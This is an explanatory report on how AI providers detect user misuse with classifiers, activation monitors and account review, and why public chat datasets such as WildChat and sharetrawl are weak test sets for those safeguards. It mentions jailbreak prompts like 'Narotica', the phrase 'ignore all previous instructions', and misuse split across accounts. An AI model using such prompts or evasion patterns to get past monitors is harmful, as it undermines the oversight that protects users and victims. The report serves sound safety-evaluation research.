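# The scarcity of real labeled misuse data for evaluating AI platform safeguards

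## How do AI providers detect misuse, and what data would test whether they succeed?

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, prohibit many uses, including fraud, hacking, the sexual exploitation of children and help with weapons. Misuse is when a person uses an AI service to cause harm or in a way that breaks the provider's usage policy. Harmful acts that a model takes on its own are not misuse, and providers run separate monitors for them. A platform safeguard is anything a provider does to prevent or stop misuse, from training a model to refuse requests to reporting a user to the police. Many safeguards use detectors, which are automated systems that flag text, conversations or accounts as likely misuse. Researchers also call them classifiers, guardrails, monitors or supervisors.

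Providers publicly describe these safeguards and release some figures on how well they work. Checking those figures requires records of real use with labels, which are recorded judgments by a person or a model about whether a message, conversation or account is misuse. Almost all such records stay inside the companies, so outside researchers mostly work with substitutes. How much this limits their research depends on how the safeguards work and what a fair test would need to include.

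### From a request to a ban

A user might ask a chatbot to write an email from a company's IT department, telling staff that their passwords expire today and giving a link to renew them. This is the classic form of a phishing email, which tricks people into typing their passwords into a fake page.

The first safeguard is the model's training. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Claude learns to recognize attempts to write malicious code or create fraudulent content, and may refuse. But it may still write an email intended for fraud if nothing in the request mentions a crime. Refusals can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a stricter refusal boundary on cybersecurity for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Two users can therefore get different answers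 to the same request.

Detectors score users' inputs and the model's outputs during a conversation. Anthropic's detectors are versions of Claude, each prompted or fine-tuned to spot particular violations, and several can run on the same conversation at once. If one flags possible spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. A simpler check compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

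OpenAI gives more detail about its detectors, though only for two areas of possible severe harm: biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns either area. If it does, a second model, called a "safety reasoner", assigns the response to a category in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if that category is high-risk. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. When their pattern suggests that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system holds back the text until a separate check clears or blocks it.

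Flags also accumulate on the account. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its detectors more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and acknowledges that these features produce both false positives and false negatives. For misuse that no single exchange reveals, Anthropic has a technique called hierarchical summarization, which summarizes each interaction and then analyzes the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account.

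A person may then review the flagged activity. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, because automated systems can detect a signal of concern without capturing intent. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer investigation or find a violation. Some business customers will do this work themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an arrangement under which a customer such as a bank keeps the records in its own cloud storage and receives the flags directly, with no Anthropic employee reading them. The bank's staff then confirm the real misuse and clear the false alarms.

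Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate a user it suspects of a violation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's record when deciding how to respond, and users can appeal. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports.

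### Four measures of a detector

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles 10,000 conversations, that 100 of them are misuse, and that its detector flags 200.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate use | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are misuse: 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall, which some papers call the detection rate, is the share of real misuse that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are misuse: 80 of 200, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate use that the detector wrongly flags: 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%. (One can compute the same four numbers for messages or accounts.)

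The provider's reviewers can read all 200 flagged conversations, and if they judge them well, they will know the precision. They can also estimate the false positive rate closely, because nearly all the other conversations are legitimate. But they can't calculate recall from the flagged conversations alone, because it also depends on how much misuse the detector missed. If the detector had missed 900 cases instead of 20, the reviewers would read the same 200 conversations and find the same 40% precision, but recall would be about 8% instead of 80%.

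When a safeguard has two tiers, testing only the second would overstate how much misuse the whole system catches. If a fast classifier sends 90% of misuse to a slower model, and that model catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches only 81%. OpenAI reports results for its two tiers together.

The same document contains an outside test that comes close to measuring two of the four quantities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, sent requests to GPT-6 Astra with a set of safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had designated for refusal (its recall) and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, a false positive rate of 4.7%. These figures describe the whole configuration rather than one detector. They are particularly useful for comparison. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so the newer system stopped more harmful requests but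 also raised more false alarms. The test cannot show precision in everyday use, because SecureBio chose the mix of harmful and benign requests. The recall was also measured on SecureBio's requests, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones that people with bad intentions really send.

### What an ideal test set would contain

Measuring all four numbers for a working service would have to start with data from real users. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, lists the obstacles to imitating them. Testers may lack the time, resources or niche expertise of a determined attacker, and a realistic imitation can itself be dangerous or unethical. It would be wrong, for example, to make sexual images of a real person without consent to test a detector. NIST also cautioned that test results may not carry over to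 real situations and that few techniques existed for judging safeguards under real-world conditions.

The test data would also have to contain misuse and ordinary traffic in their true proportions. Providers have the traffic, but they do not usually build their tests that way. To evaluate its misuse monitor, OpenAI combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real use, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behavior it had not seen in practice. This mix is useful for finding weak spots, but it overrepresents hard cases, so it cannot show how often the monitor interrupts ordinary users, such as a chemistry student doing homework. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on the difficult conversations it uses to test the model's own answers do not represent average traffic.

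The data would need to come from current models because old conversations become less useful for testing safeguards. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model, and a transcript from an older model does not contain the activations that the new classifiers take as input. The ways people use models also change. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes its revisions partly to the longer and more independent work that Claude had taken on within a year, and partly to new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Even perfectly labeled chats from before those changes could leave out the misuse that matters most now.

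Some detectors work only on whole account histories, so evaluators need those histories to test them. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across multiple sessions and accounts, so a provider that analyzes each interaction and then discards it will miss the pattern. For this reason, it introduced 30-day data retention with its model Fable 5. Evaluators can't use a test set of single prompts to measure whether the retained data help.

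Labels would have to be reliable, and so at least independent of the detector under test. That independence is hard to achieve when models do much of the judging. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, and in its pre-release safety evaluations it also uses its models to grade Claude's answers, with human review as an additional check. A detector and a grader from the same family of models may well share blind spots, and their agreement would then look like accuracy even when both are wrong.

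Last, the set would have to include the misuse that the provider's own detectors missed. In the invented example, these are the 20 misuse conversations that the detector did not flag. Such cases are the hardest to obtain because people generally review only what has been flagged. In describing its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI states that internal expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". A conversation that no classifier flags therefore gets no human review or label, and the company's records do not distinguish it from legitimate use.

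Providers can find missed cases in other ways, but each finds only some of them. One is user reports, which OpenAI accepts and which Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes as one of two pillars of its system for the services that the EU law covers. User reports work tolerably well on a social network, because the victims of abuse see it. But a chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant, and if that person is a fraudster, nobody else is there to report it. The people who receive the fraudster's phishing email may never learn that an AI model wrote it.

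Providers also employ investigators. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that looks for misuse its detectors might have missed, by checking for unusual spikes in account activity, comparing internal data with outside reports and watching hacker forums. These methods do find misuse, but they favor operations large or strange enough to leave traces elsewhere. The published cases are an even narrower selection. Anthropic describes those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which include a network of fake dating apps, as its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse.

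Audits could fill the gap in principle. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* mentions regular audits of its classifiers and human reviews to check the automated systems. But an audit will reveal missed cases only if the auditors read conversations that nothing flagged. In the invented example, they would find one case of misuse in every 490 unflagged conversations, so they would have to read many innocent people's chats. Secrecy is therefore only part of the problem, because even a provider that released all its files would still need someone to find and label the misuse it had missed.

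### Labeling one phishing email

A misuse label is a judgment under a particular set of rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit political campaigning. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalized vote targeting. A batch of letters tailored to individual voters would therefore be misuse under OpenAI's 2025 rules. At Anthropic, it would be misuse before November 12, 2026, but not automatically after that date. A dataset that pooled such conversations without recording the provider and date would contain contradictory labels, even though each was correct under the rules that applied.

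Researchers cannot treat every ban as a label for misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) includes violations of the Supported Region Policy among the grounds for enforcement, so a list of banned accounts may mix scammers with people who only signed in from an unsupported country.

Fraud can be hard to identify from a single message, even though both companies prohibit it. A criminal might request the password email described earlier, but so might a security trainer who wants to find out which employees click on suspicious links, and the two requests can match word for word. Experts cannot separate them by reading more carefully, because the difference lies in what the person intends to do with the email. Providers know this, and for some kinds of request they have stopped relying on the text. OpenAI's Daybreak program, for example, gives verified security professionals wider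 access. On a set of tasks that imitate attacks for testing purposes, GPT-6 Astra completed 7.4% under the standard safeguards and 76.9% under a Daybreak setting. Whether OpenAI accepts such a request therefore depends heavily on who is asking, which an outsider with an anonymized transcript cannot see.

The rest of the conversation helps somewhat. If the user next asks for a page that tells employees they have fallen for a test and explains the warning signs, that points to a trainer. A request for a page that stores the passwords and forwards them to a private address suggests a criminal. However, a careful criminal will open by claiming to be a trainer, and neither the model nor a later reader can verify the claim from the text. A label based on the conversation is therefore a judgment about how plausible the user's story sounds. Models also differ in how readily they accept such claims.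 Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

The account's history usually makes the purpose of a request clearer. One user may have prepared a phishing exercise for the same employer every quarter and written training slides in between. Another may have requested versions of the email in the names of forty banks, in nine languages, and then asked for help sorting a list of passwords. Those forty requests could hardly pass as an exercise when seen together, although any one of them could. OpenAI similarly notes that a message about violence that seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several.

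Even so, an account doesn't always represent one person. A thief may have stolen the trainer's login, and the account's years of honest use would then make the thief look legitimate. When developers build a model into their own products, one developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people. Anthropic lets developers attach a scrambled ID for each of their users so that it can pinpoint violations, and OpenAI offers something similar, but developers can choose not to use these IDs. Without them, one phisher using a legitimate writing tool could cause all of the tool's customers to be labeled as misusers, or could go unnoticed among them.

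Some phishing can be detected only by looking across a group of accounts. For example, one account might write the email asking for passwords, a second might build a copy of the company's login page, and a third might translate the victims' replies. Separately, these look like the work of a trainer, a web designer and a translator, and a reviewer who read each account's full history could reasonably clear all three. Detecting the misuse requires linking the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or web address, and that information is outside the conversations. OpenAI plans for this in cybersecurity by assessing risk at the level of whole campaigns, because users can combine permissible steps across sessions and accounts.

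The choice of level (message, account or group) affects the measures as well as the labels. Suppose a ring of five accounts sends 1,000 phishing requests and the detectors flag 50, all from one account, which the provider then bans. Recall is 5% by message and 20% by account. At the group level, the provider has caught the ring only if its investigators trace the other four accounts from the first. A provider could truthfully publish any of these results as its recall, and a reader who did not know the unit could not tell how much phishing had gone through.

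## Which public datasets contain real conversations, and how well is misuse labeled in them?

An AI provider could publish real conversations with its reviewers' judgments. OpenAI came close in August 2022, a few months before it launched ChatGPT, when it released a labeled dataset for evaluating moderation detectors with the paper describing its own, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). But the texts in that dataset came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from a language model. OpenAI also had a test set of text that customers had sent to its models, which it withheld "for privacy and legal reasons". The labels cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, but not fraud or hacking, so a phishing email would count as clean.

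One of the paper's experiments suggests how much the withheld data matters. It compared two detectors on production traffic. One was trained on about 90,000 public texts and 69,000 synthetic ones, and the other also had 60,000 labeled production samples. With the production samples, a score combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.55 to 0.84 for hate and from 0.09 to 0.62 for self-harm. The experiment varied the training data, not the test data, but if a detector learns so little about real traffic from public text, a good result on public text is weak evidence that the detector works on real traffic.

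OpenAI's practice had not changed by June 2026. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that the company trained and tested its current moderation model partly on production data, but gives results only for public data. Researchers still use the 2022 set. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), for example, includes it as one of four benchmarks. Outsiders assembled the main public collections of real conversations, either by running free chatbots or by gathering chats that people had shared online, and none of these collections comes from a provider's enforcement records.

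### Free chatbots in exchange for data

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses. An academic team collected them from April to August 2023 on a website where anyone could chat with 25 language models for free and without registering. Part of the site was Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two models. Visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the team to release their conversations.

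The dataset is now mainly a record of early chatbots. Almost half of its conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default, while only 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Each message includes the output of OpenAI's moderation detector, which flagged messages in 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. Of those conversations, 33,968 had a flag for sexual content. Zheng and colleagues found many potentially harmful conversations that the detector had not flagged, and warned that its recall might be low.

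Human labels on similar traffic suggest that the flags in LMSYS-Chat-1M may mark only a small part of its toxic messages. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled visitors' opening messages to the Vicuna demo from two weeks of spring 2023. Four researchers labeled about 7% of the 10,166 messages as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaking, which means using a trick prompt to get a model to ignore its rules. OpenAI's detector caught only 12% of the toxic messages, though 84% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Perspective, a detector that many sites use on online comments, caught 3%. One can't simply scale up the LMSYS-Chat-1M flags to match these results, because OpenAI updated its detector that year and the researchers' idea of toxicity differed from OpenAI's categories.

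ToxicChat has the most human labeling of any dataset discussed here, but according to Lin and colleagues, people annotated only 5,634 of its messages. The other 4,532 count as non-toxic largely because Perspective gave them a very low score. In a trial, this shortcut missed an estimated one in 48 toxic messages, so it probably caused few errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) later audited cases where its own judgments differed from ToxicChat's. Some disagreements arose because the chatbot's reply was missing, and others because policies set different thresholds for erotica or harassment. A bigger limitation for testing safeguards is ToxicChat's definition of toxicity, which comes from earlier work on offensive language and can miss misuse that isn't offensive, such as a polite request for a phishing email.

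*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) also offered free access in exchange for data, but with stronger models. It gave visitors access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and published 1,039,785 conversations. Its consent procedure was unusually explicit. Visitors first agreed to a statement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirmed in a second window that the researchers could publish it.

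OpenAI's detector and an open-source one called Detoxify labeled the conversations in WildChat. At least one of them flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the researchers checked examples that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic, so each detector missed many toxic messages that the other caught. Of the messages that OpenAI's detector flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so WildChat has comparatively little labeled material on other kinds of misuse.

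The project later grew into WildChat-4.8M. Its public release runs to July 31, 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), and 90% of its conversations are with newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. Its creators removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full version. Researchers could use the remaining 3.2 million as ordinary traffic to measure false positives, but probably not as a source of misuse. The release is also repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about a million distinct English conversations from it that were not in the older release, and roughly 248,000 remained after repeated wording was filtered out.

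### Conversations that people shared

Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 by searching the Internet Archive for these links. About 103,000 are from ChatGPT, and the rest are from Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude (946). The conversations took place on the companies' own products, with whatever safeguards the companies had switched on at the time. A demo running through a developer interface may not have the same safeguards.

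The same two detectors that labeled WildChat flagged much less here. OpenAI's flagged 2.9% of users' messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to self-selection, since people presumably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat and is the closest public dataset to a test set for misuse detectors. Its maintainers say they built it because public chat datasets lag 6 to 12 months behind live traffic and often leave out harmful output, which makes it hard to test monitors on real use. On September 9, 2026, it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. About 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list. The maintainers found the rest through web archives, code repositories, social networks, forums and security services that scan links, then opened each page in a browser to copy the conversation. They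 add new conversations weekly and approve each access request by hand.

The data are recent for this field. Of the conversations with a date, 81% are from 2025 or 2026, including 104,778 from 2026. These figures somewhat overstate how recent the data are, because a conversation without a creation date gets the date the maintainers captured it. A 2024 chat captured in 2026 could therefore count as a 2026 chat.

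Two models produced the main labels. A cheap model, GLM-5.3-flash, scored each conversation first, and any that scored 5 or more went on to Claude Opus 4.8, which assigned a harm score from 0 to 100 and a list of categories. A harm score of 50 or more counts as a flag. Of the 243,997 conversations, about 92,000 reached the second stage and 14,998 (6.15%) were flagged. The maintainers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to audit the first model's rejections for missed cases. The release includes both scores, so researchers can choose a stricter or looser threshold than 50.

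Misinformation dominates the result. It appears in 12,564 of the flagged conversations, or 84%, and deception comes next with 6,807. The topics that worry providers most are rare:

| Category in *sharetrawl* | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 12,564 |
| Deception | 6,807 |
| Defamation | 4,057 |
| Hate and harassment | 2,424 |
| Privacy | 2,253 |
| Sexual | 1,921 |
| Jailbreak | 1,173 |
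| Illicit | 1,099 |
| Self-harm | 783 |
| Violence | 503 |
| Cyber | 483 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 326 |

One conversation can belong to several categories, and the table omits some smaller or unspecific categories. The list has no category for fraud, so anyone looking for phishing would have to search through deception, illicit and cyber and judge each case. Some categories also overlap. "hate_harassment", "harassment" and "harassment_hate" are separate entries, with 2,424, 251 and 20 conversations, and anyone using the counts would have to merge them first.

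A few hundred cases are enough to find examples of a detector's mistakes, but too few for comparisons once they are split into groups. For instance, Claude conversations make up 574 of the 14,998 flags. At the same share, about 18 of the cyber cases would involve Claude, and splitting those by model version or type of attack would leave very few in each group.

The flag rate also varies by platform: 10.4% for Grok, 7.3% for Claude, 4.1% for ChatGPT, 3.5% for Gemini and 2.3% for Perplexity. Grok supplies a third of the conversations but more than half of the flags, so a detector's overall result on this dataset would depend heavily on how well it handles Grok chats.

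The main collections compare as follows.

| Dataset | Size | Dates and models | Consent | Source of labels | Share flagged | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | Apr–Aug 2023; mostly Vicuna | Terms of use | OpenAI's detector | 5% of conversations | Hobbyists and researchers testing models |
| ToxicChat | 10,166 opening messages | Mar–Apr 2023; Vicuna | Notice on the demo site | Four researchers, after an automatic filter | 7% of messages | As above, and almost all English |
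| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations | Apr 2023–Apr 2024; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Two-step agreement | Detoxify and OpenAI's detector | 10.5% of user messages, by either detector | Anonymous and technical users |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 conversations | To July 2025; mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini | Opt-in | Toxic conversations removed | Not applicable | Little misuse left; many repeats |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Apr 2023–Oct 2025; five platforms | User created a public link | Detoxify and OpenAI's detector | 4.1% and 2.9% of user messages | Chats that people chose to share |
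| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 conversations | Mostly 2025–2026; nine platforms | User created a public link | Two language models | 6.15% of conversations | As above, with many Grok chats |

The flagged shares are not estimates of how common misuse is. They use different units and detectors, and sometimes different thresholds for the same detector. WildChat and ShareChat count a message as toxic when Detoxify scores it above 0.1, while *sharetrawl* uses 0.5. For comparison, Markov and colleagues found undesired content in 3.4% of randomly chosen production samples in 2022, but that figure also depends on their definitions and on who the customers were before ChatGPT.

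### Who uses a free demo or shares a chat

These datasets meet the first requirement of an ideal test set, since real people wrote the messages for their own purposes. But those people are an unusual group. Zheng and colleagues describe most visitors to their site as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, says its service mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector. It also says anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration.

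The rate of flagged misuse also varies by model. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analyzed the harassment and hate flags on 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The share of conversations with such a flag ranged from 0.5% for Claude 1 to 7.2% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 7% in users' opening messages, but only from 0.3% to 2.3% in messages that followed a reply. Most of the difference between models therefore arose before the model had written anything. Some models attracted people who wanted to provoke them or test them with provocative prompts.

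The platform differences in *sharetrawl* could easily have the same kind of cause. Grok is built into the social network X, and people may be especially likely to post Grok chats that argue about political rumors. Perplexity is a search tool, and people mostly share its answers to factual questions. Reading the flag rates as a safety ranking of the companies would be a mistake.

Professional criminals are probably scarce in all of these datasets. A fraudster has good reason to avoid a chatbot that announces it will publish the conversation, and no obvious reason to post a link to a draft phishing email. According to *sharetrawl*'s maintainers, people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", so the misuse they share will tend to be eye-catching, such as a chatbot insulting a politician. There may be exceptions, since free, anonymous access to GPT-4 would have appealed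 to some people who couldn't or wouldn't open an OpenAI account.

People can also share chats by accident, which might let some more private material into the datasets. Fortune (2025) reported that Google indexed more than 4,500 shared chats, some highly personal, when OpenAI offered an option that made them discoverable by search engines. Users had opted in and seen a disclaimer. OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026) dates a similar exposure of Claude chats to July 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, users had published those chats with an option called "Anyone with a link", and more than 200 reportedly turned up in search results. The Internet Archive, which ShareChat drew on, raises the same problem. A researcher found more than 130,000 conversations there, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other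 LLM Chats Readable*.

This weakens the case for consent. Someone who sends a link to one friend has not clearly agreed to appear in a research dataset, even though, as Yan and colleagues point out, users created the links voluntarily and an ethics board approved their collection. WildChat's users at least had to agree to publication. The trade-off is that clearer warnings make people with something to hide more likely to leave.

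Nearly all of this data is also ordinary chat. Someone who misuses a coding agent, or who sends thousands of automated requests through a developer account, does not normally produce a shareable chat page. *sharetrawl* has 2,126 conversations from Manus, an AI agent service, but that is under 1% of the total. Researchers have mostly had to stage misuse to test agent monitors. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), for example, takes its harmful tasks from existing test sets, and a model wrote the rest of each record in a simulated environment.

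### What the labels mean

Models supplied most of the labels in these datasets, and different models often disagree. *sharetrawl* ran both Detoxify and Llama Guard, a small safety model from Meta, on 1,985,426 individual messages. Detoxify flagged 1.7% of them and Llama Guard flagged 4.8%, so someone who treated the flags as the truth would count about 34,000 harmful messages using Detoxify or 95,000 using Llama Guard.

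Detectors disagree partly because they measure different things, not only because some are better than others. Zeng and colleagues compared the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's detector with a list of patterns for hostility toward the chatbot, such as insults and commands to ignore all previous instructions. The patterns matched 31,755 messages and OpenAI's detector flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 were in both groups. In a sample of messages that only OpenAI's detector had flagged, 8% contained hostility toward the chatbot. Most of the others were requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes.

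Neither offensive nor sexual text is in itself misuse in the sense that matters for platform safeguards. Insulting a chatbot harms nobody, and whether a request for a racist joke or erotica breaks the rules depends on the provider. A request to translate a scam message can be misuse without containing any toxic language. If a detector scored perfectly on ToxicChat or on WildChat's flags, we would know that it recognizes offensive and sexual text, but very little about how well it detects fraud or hacking.

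The categories in *sharetrawl* are closer to what a provider would want, but its labels record harm rather than misuse. If someone asks in good faith whether a vaccine is dangerous and the chatbot invents a study, the conversation contains misinformation even though the user did nothing wrong. Since 84% of the flagged conversations carry the misinformation label, it would be important to know how many are of this kind. The release also labels individual messages separately, which could help researchers find the cases where the harm began with the user's request, but would not establish what the user intended.

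No person has checked the main labels, which the maintainers describe as "model judgements, not human annotated nor the truth", so the precision of the 14,998 flags is unknown. The labels are also not independent of detectors built from Claude, because the final judge was a Claude model. The models read conversations longer than 40,000 characters one stretch at a time, and the labels keep the strongest verdict. This gives a long conversation more chances to trigger a false alarm, and it could hide a plan that looks harmful only when the stretches are read together.

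Human labels would help, but ToxicChat suggests that producing them takes a lot of work. Its team labeled the messages themselves because the data was sensitive and they wanted annotators they could trust. Even with a filter that removed about 60% of the work, they labeled fewer than 6,000 messages.

Repetition reduces the value of the labels further. Zeng and colleagues found that 37% of the flagged messages in their data exactly duplicated an earlier one. Jailbreak prompts in particular circulate online, and people paste them in whole. In WildChat, a single prompt, "Narotica", which tells the model to write explicit stories, appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. A detector that recognizes this prompt would catch thousands of cases, so its recall would greatly overstate its ability to detect new jailbreaks.

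Finally, the older labels describe the behavior of models that have since changed. In WildChat, the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update. If one update could change replies that much, transcripts from 2023 are a poor guide to how a current model would respond to the same request.

### What redaction removes

Most of the teams tried to remove personal information before release. WildChat and ShareChat used Microsoft's Presidio tool to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. The LMSYS-Chat-1M team tried to drop entire conversations that contained such details. This protects users and the people they write about, and the teams probably could not have released the data responsibly without it.

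However, these details often identify misuse. A phishing email looks much like a template for a legitimate notice once its sender, link and bank name are removed. Without names, a reader can't tell whether a cruel story is about a fictional character or the user's former partner. A web address that appears in many conversations could show that they belong to one campaign, but not if it has been redacted. A detector in use at a company runs on the complete text, so its score on redacted text could be lower than its real performance. The score could also be higher if the placeholders for personal details happen to be more common in harmful conversations.

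*sharetrawl* takes the opposite approach. Its maintainers warn that it contains personal information, and they rely on controlled access, a ban on identifying people and a procedure for removal requests. This makes the data more useful but increases the risk to the people in them. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) had already analyzed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for privacy risks. When *sharetrawl*'s maintainers remove a conversation on request, they also delete it from earlier versions, so a team that repeats a test a month later may not be able to use exactly the same set.

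An automatic screen keeps material that sexualizes or exploits children out of *sharetrawl*, and the maintainers also withhold any conversation the screening model refuses to judge. They have little choice, but this means outsiders can't use the dataset to test safeguards against one of the most serious kinds of misuse.

### Why bans and victims are missing

A provider's strongest labels come from investigations that use an account's whole history. Most of the public datasets don't include such histories. ShareChat counts users only for Perplexity, and the published fields of *sharetrawl* include no user identifier, so researchers couldn't tell if ten chats came from the same scammer. WildChat is a partial exception because it includes hashed IP addresses and some browser information, with about five conversations per address. Researchers could use these to reconstruct some users' histories,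 though with errors, because people's addresses change and several people can share one.

The datasets also don't show who was banned. In the free demos, visitors had no accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic, so the researchers sent the visitors' messages through their own accounts. If OpenAI had objected to one visitor's requests, it could have acted against the researchers' access but not against that visitor. People who share links to their chats usually do have accounts, but the public page shows only the conversation, not whether the provider reviewed it or banned the user.

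Actual harm is even harder to confirm. A phishing email does its damage later and on another website, so the chat does not record it. A public transcript can show at most that someone asked for something harmful and the model supplied it.

AI companies hold some of the missing information about bans. *sharetrawl* stores the original link for nearly every conversation, and the company that issued a link could presumably trace it to an account. The company could then answer yes or no on whether it had taken action against that account, without revealing whose it was. The answers would cover only people who share their chats, but outsiders could compare them with the judgments of Claude Opus 4.8.

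## Why do providers rarely release labeled misuse data?

OpenAI cited only privacy and legal reasons for withholding its test set of customer text in 2022. Outside observers suspect other motives as well. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights nonprofit, describes the risks of sharing chat logs. Users could lose their privacy, and might stop using chatbots for sensitive but beneficial purposes if they feared exposure. Researchers could end up with illegal images. Companies could lose trade secrets, help their competitors and damage their own reputations.

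Nicholas was writing about chat logs in general. Misuse labels make the privacy problem worse, because each label amounts to an accusation that a user did something wrong. Competition is probably less of a concern with misuse data, since a few thousand scam attempts would be of little use for building a rival chatbot.

### Privacy

Removing the names from a chat doesn't make it anonymous. OpenAI (2025) made this argument in a court filing about its own de-identification process, which removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers but does not aim to catch confidential source code, medical details or financial information. A few such details can be enough to identify someone. OpenAI cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users, without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches.

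People tend to disclose more to chatbots than to search engines. ShareGPT, an early collection of ChatGPT conversations, is no longer publicly available because it contained social security numbers and other personal details, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

Publishing misuse labels would expose some innocent people as suspects. In the invented example from earlier, 120 of the 200 conversations the detector flagged were legitimate, so publishing all the flags would expose more innocent users than guilty ones. Human review would remove many of these errors but not all. If reviewers mistook a security trainer for a phisher, the trainer would struggle to prove otherwise from the text. Misuse chats also contain information about people who never used the chatbot. If a stalker asks for help finding a former partner, most of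 the personal details in the conversation are the victim's, so deleting the stalker's name does not protect the victim.

Users consider their chatbot conversations private. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails but lower than for text messages. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT history, with the recipient, purpose, content, location and safeguards varied at random. Their judgments depended on whether users knew about the collection and whether someone had anonymized the data and removed personal details. The recipient and purpose made no detectable difference. Participants rated sharing with a university scientist no more favorably than sharing with an insurance company, and studying the risks of AI no more favorably than personalizing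 advertising.

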